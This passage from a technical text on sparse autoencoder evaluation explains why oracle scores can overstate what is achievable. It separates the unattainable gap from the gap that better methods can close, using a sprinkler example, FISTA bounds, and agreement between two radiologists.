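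The true codes of an artificial dataset can have the same problem. In the rain and sprinkler example from Vafaii and colleagues, the exact probability that the sprinkler is on is 0.292 when lawn wetness is 2 and the roof is half wet. An oracle that returns the true code is always right. From the wetness alone, no method can do better than answering "off", which is right 70.8% of the time. The one-pass encoder estimates the probability as 0.139, so it also answers "off". Its estimate is poor, but its accuracy on this input is as high as the wetness allows, even though it is 29 points below the oracle's.

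The gap between an oracle and a learned part therefore has two components:

S_oracle − S_learned = (S_oracle − S_attainable) + (S_attainable − S_learned)

S_attainable is the best score possible for a method that sees only the input. Better methods can close the gap between S_learned and S_attainable, but not the gap between S_attainable and S_oracle.

### Estimating the attainable ceiling

If the data come from a small enough generator, a researcher can calculate the attainable ceiling exactly from the probability of every possible code for each input, as in the sprinkler example. This calculation quickly becomes impossible as the number of features grows.

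For larger problems, the score of any method that uses only the input is a lower bound on the best achievable score. In experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, FISTA with the true dictionary reached an MCC over codes of about 0.95, so the best achievable score was at most about 0.05 below perfect. Because FISTA was given the dictionary, this bound applies to inferring the codes, not to learning the dictionary as well.

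The bound is much looser in the 16-feature experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, where the best score was about 0.75. The attainable score is at least that high, but it could be well below 1. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give a rule that n features with k active need 2k ln(n/k) dimensions. That is about 10 dimensions for 16 features with three active, and this data had eight. The rule is rough for such a small problem, but it suggests that some of the remaining 0.25 may be unattainable.

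The same rule gives about 200 dimensions for the toy data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which had only 100, so perfect codes may be unattainable there. Perfect directions do seem attainable, at least when all features fire equally often, because the TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in that case. The best attainable value therefore has to be worked out separately for each stage and each score.

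Whether an oracle is a fair standard also depends on the size of the learned part. Chanin's perfect SAE is fair in this respect because it has no more directions than the trained SAEs, but its encoder returns exact strengths that may be impossible to infer from the activations.

For images and text, people can provide a rough estimate of how well a model could score. A second radiologist could label the concepts from the same x-rays without seeing the first radiologist's labels. If the two agree on 90% of the labels, a model that also agrees with the first radiologist 90% of the time may have little left to gain, even though an oracle using the first radiologist's labels would score 100%. The estimate is rough because a model can pick up details that people miss and both radiologists can make the same mistake.
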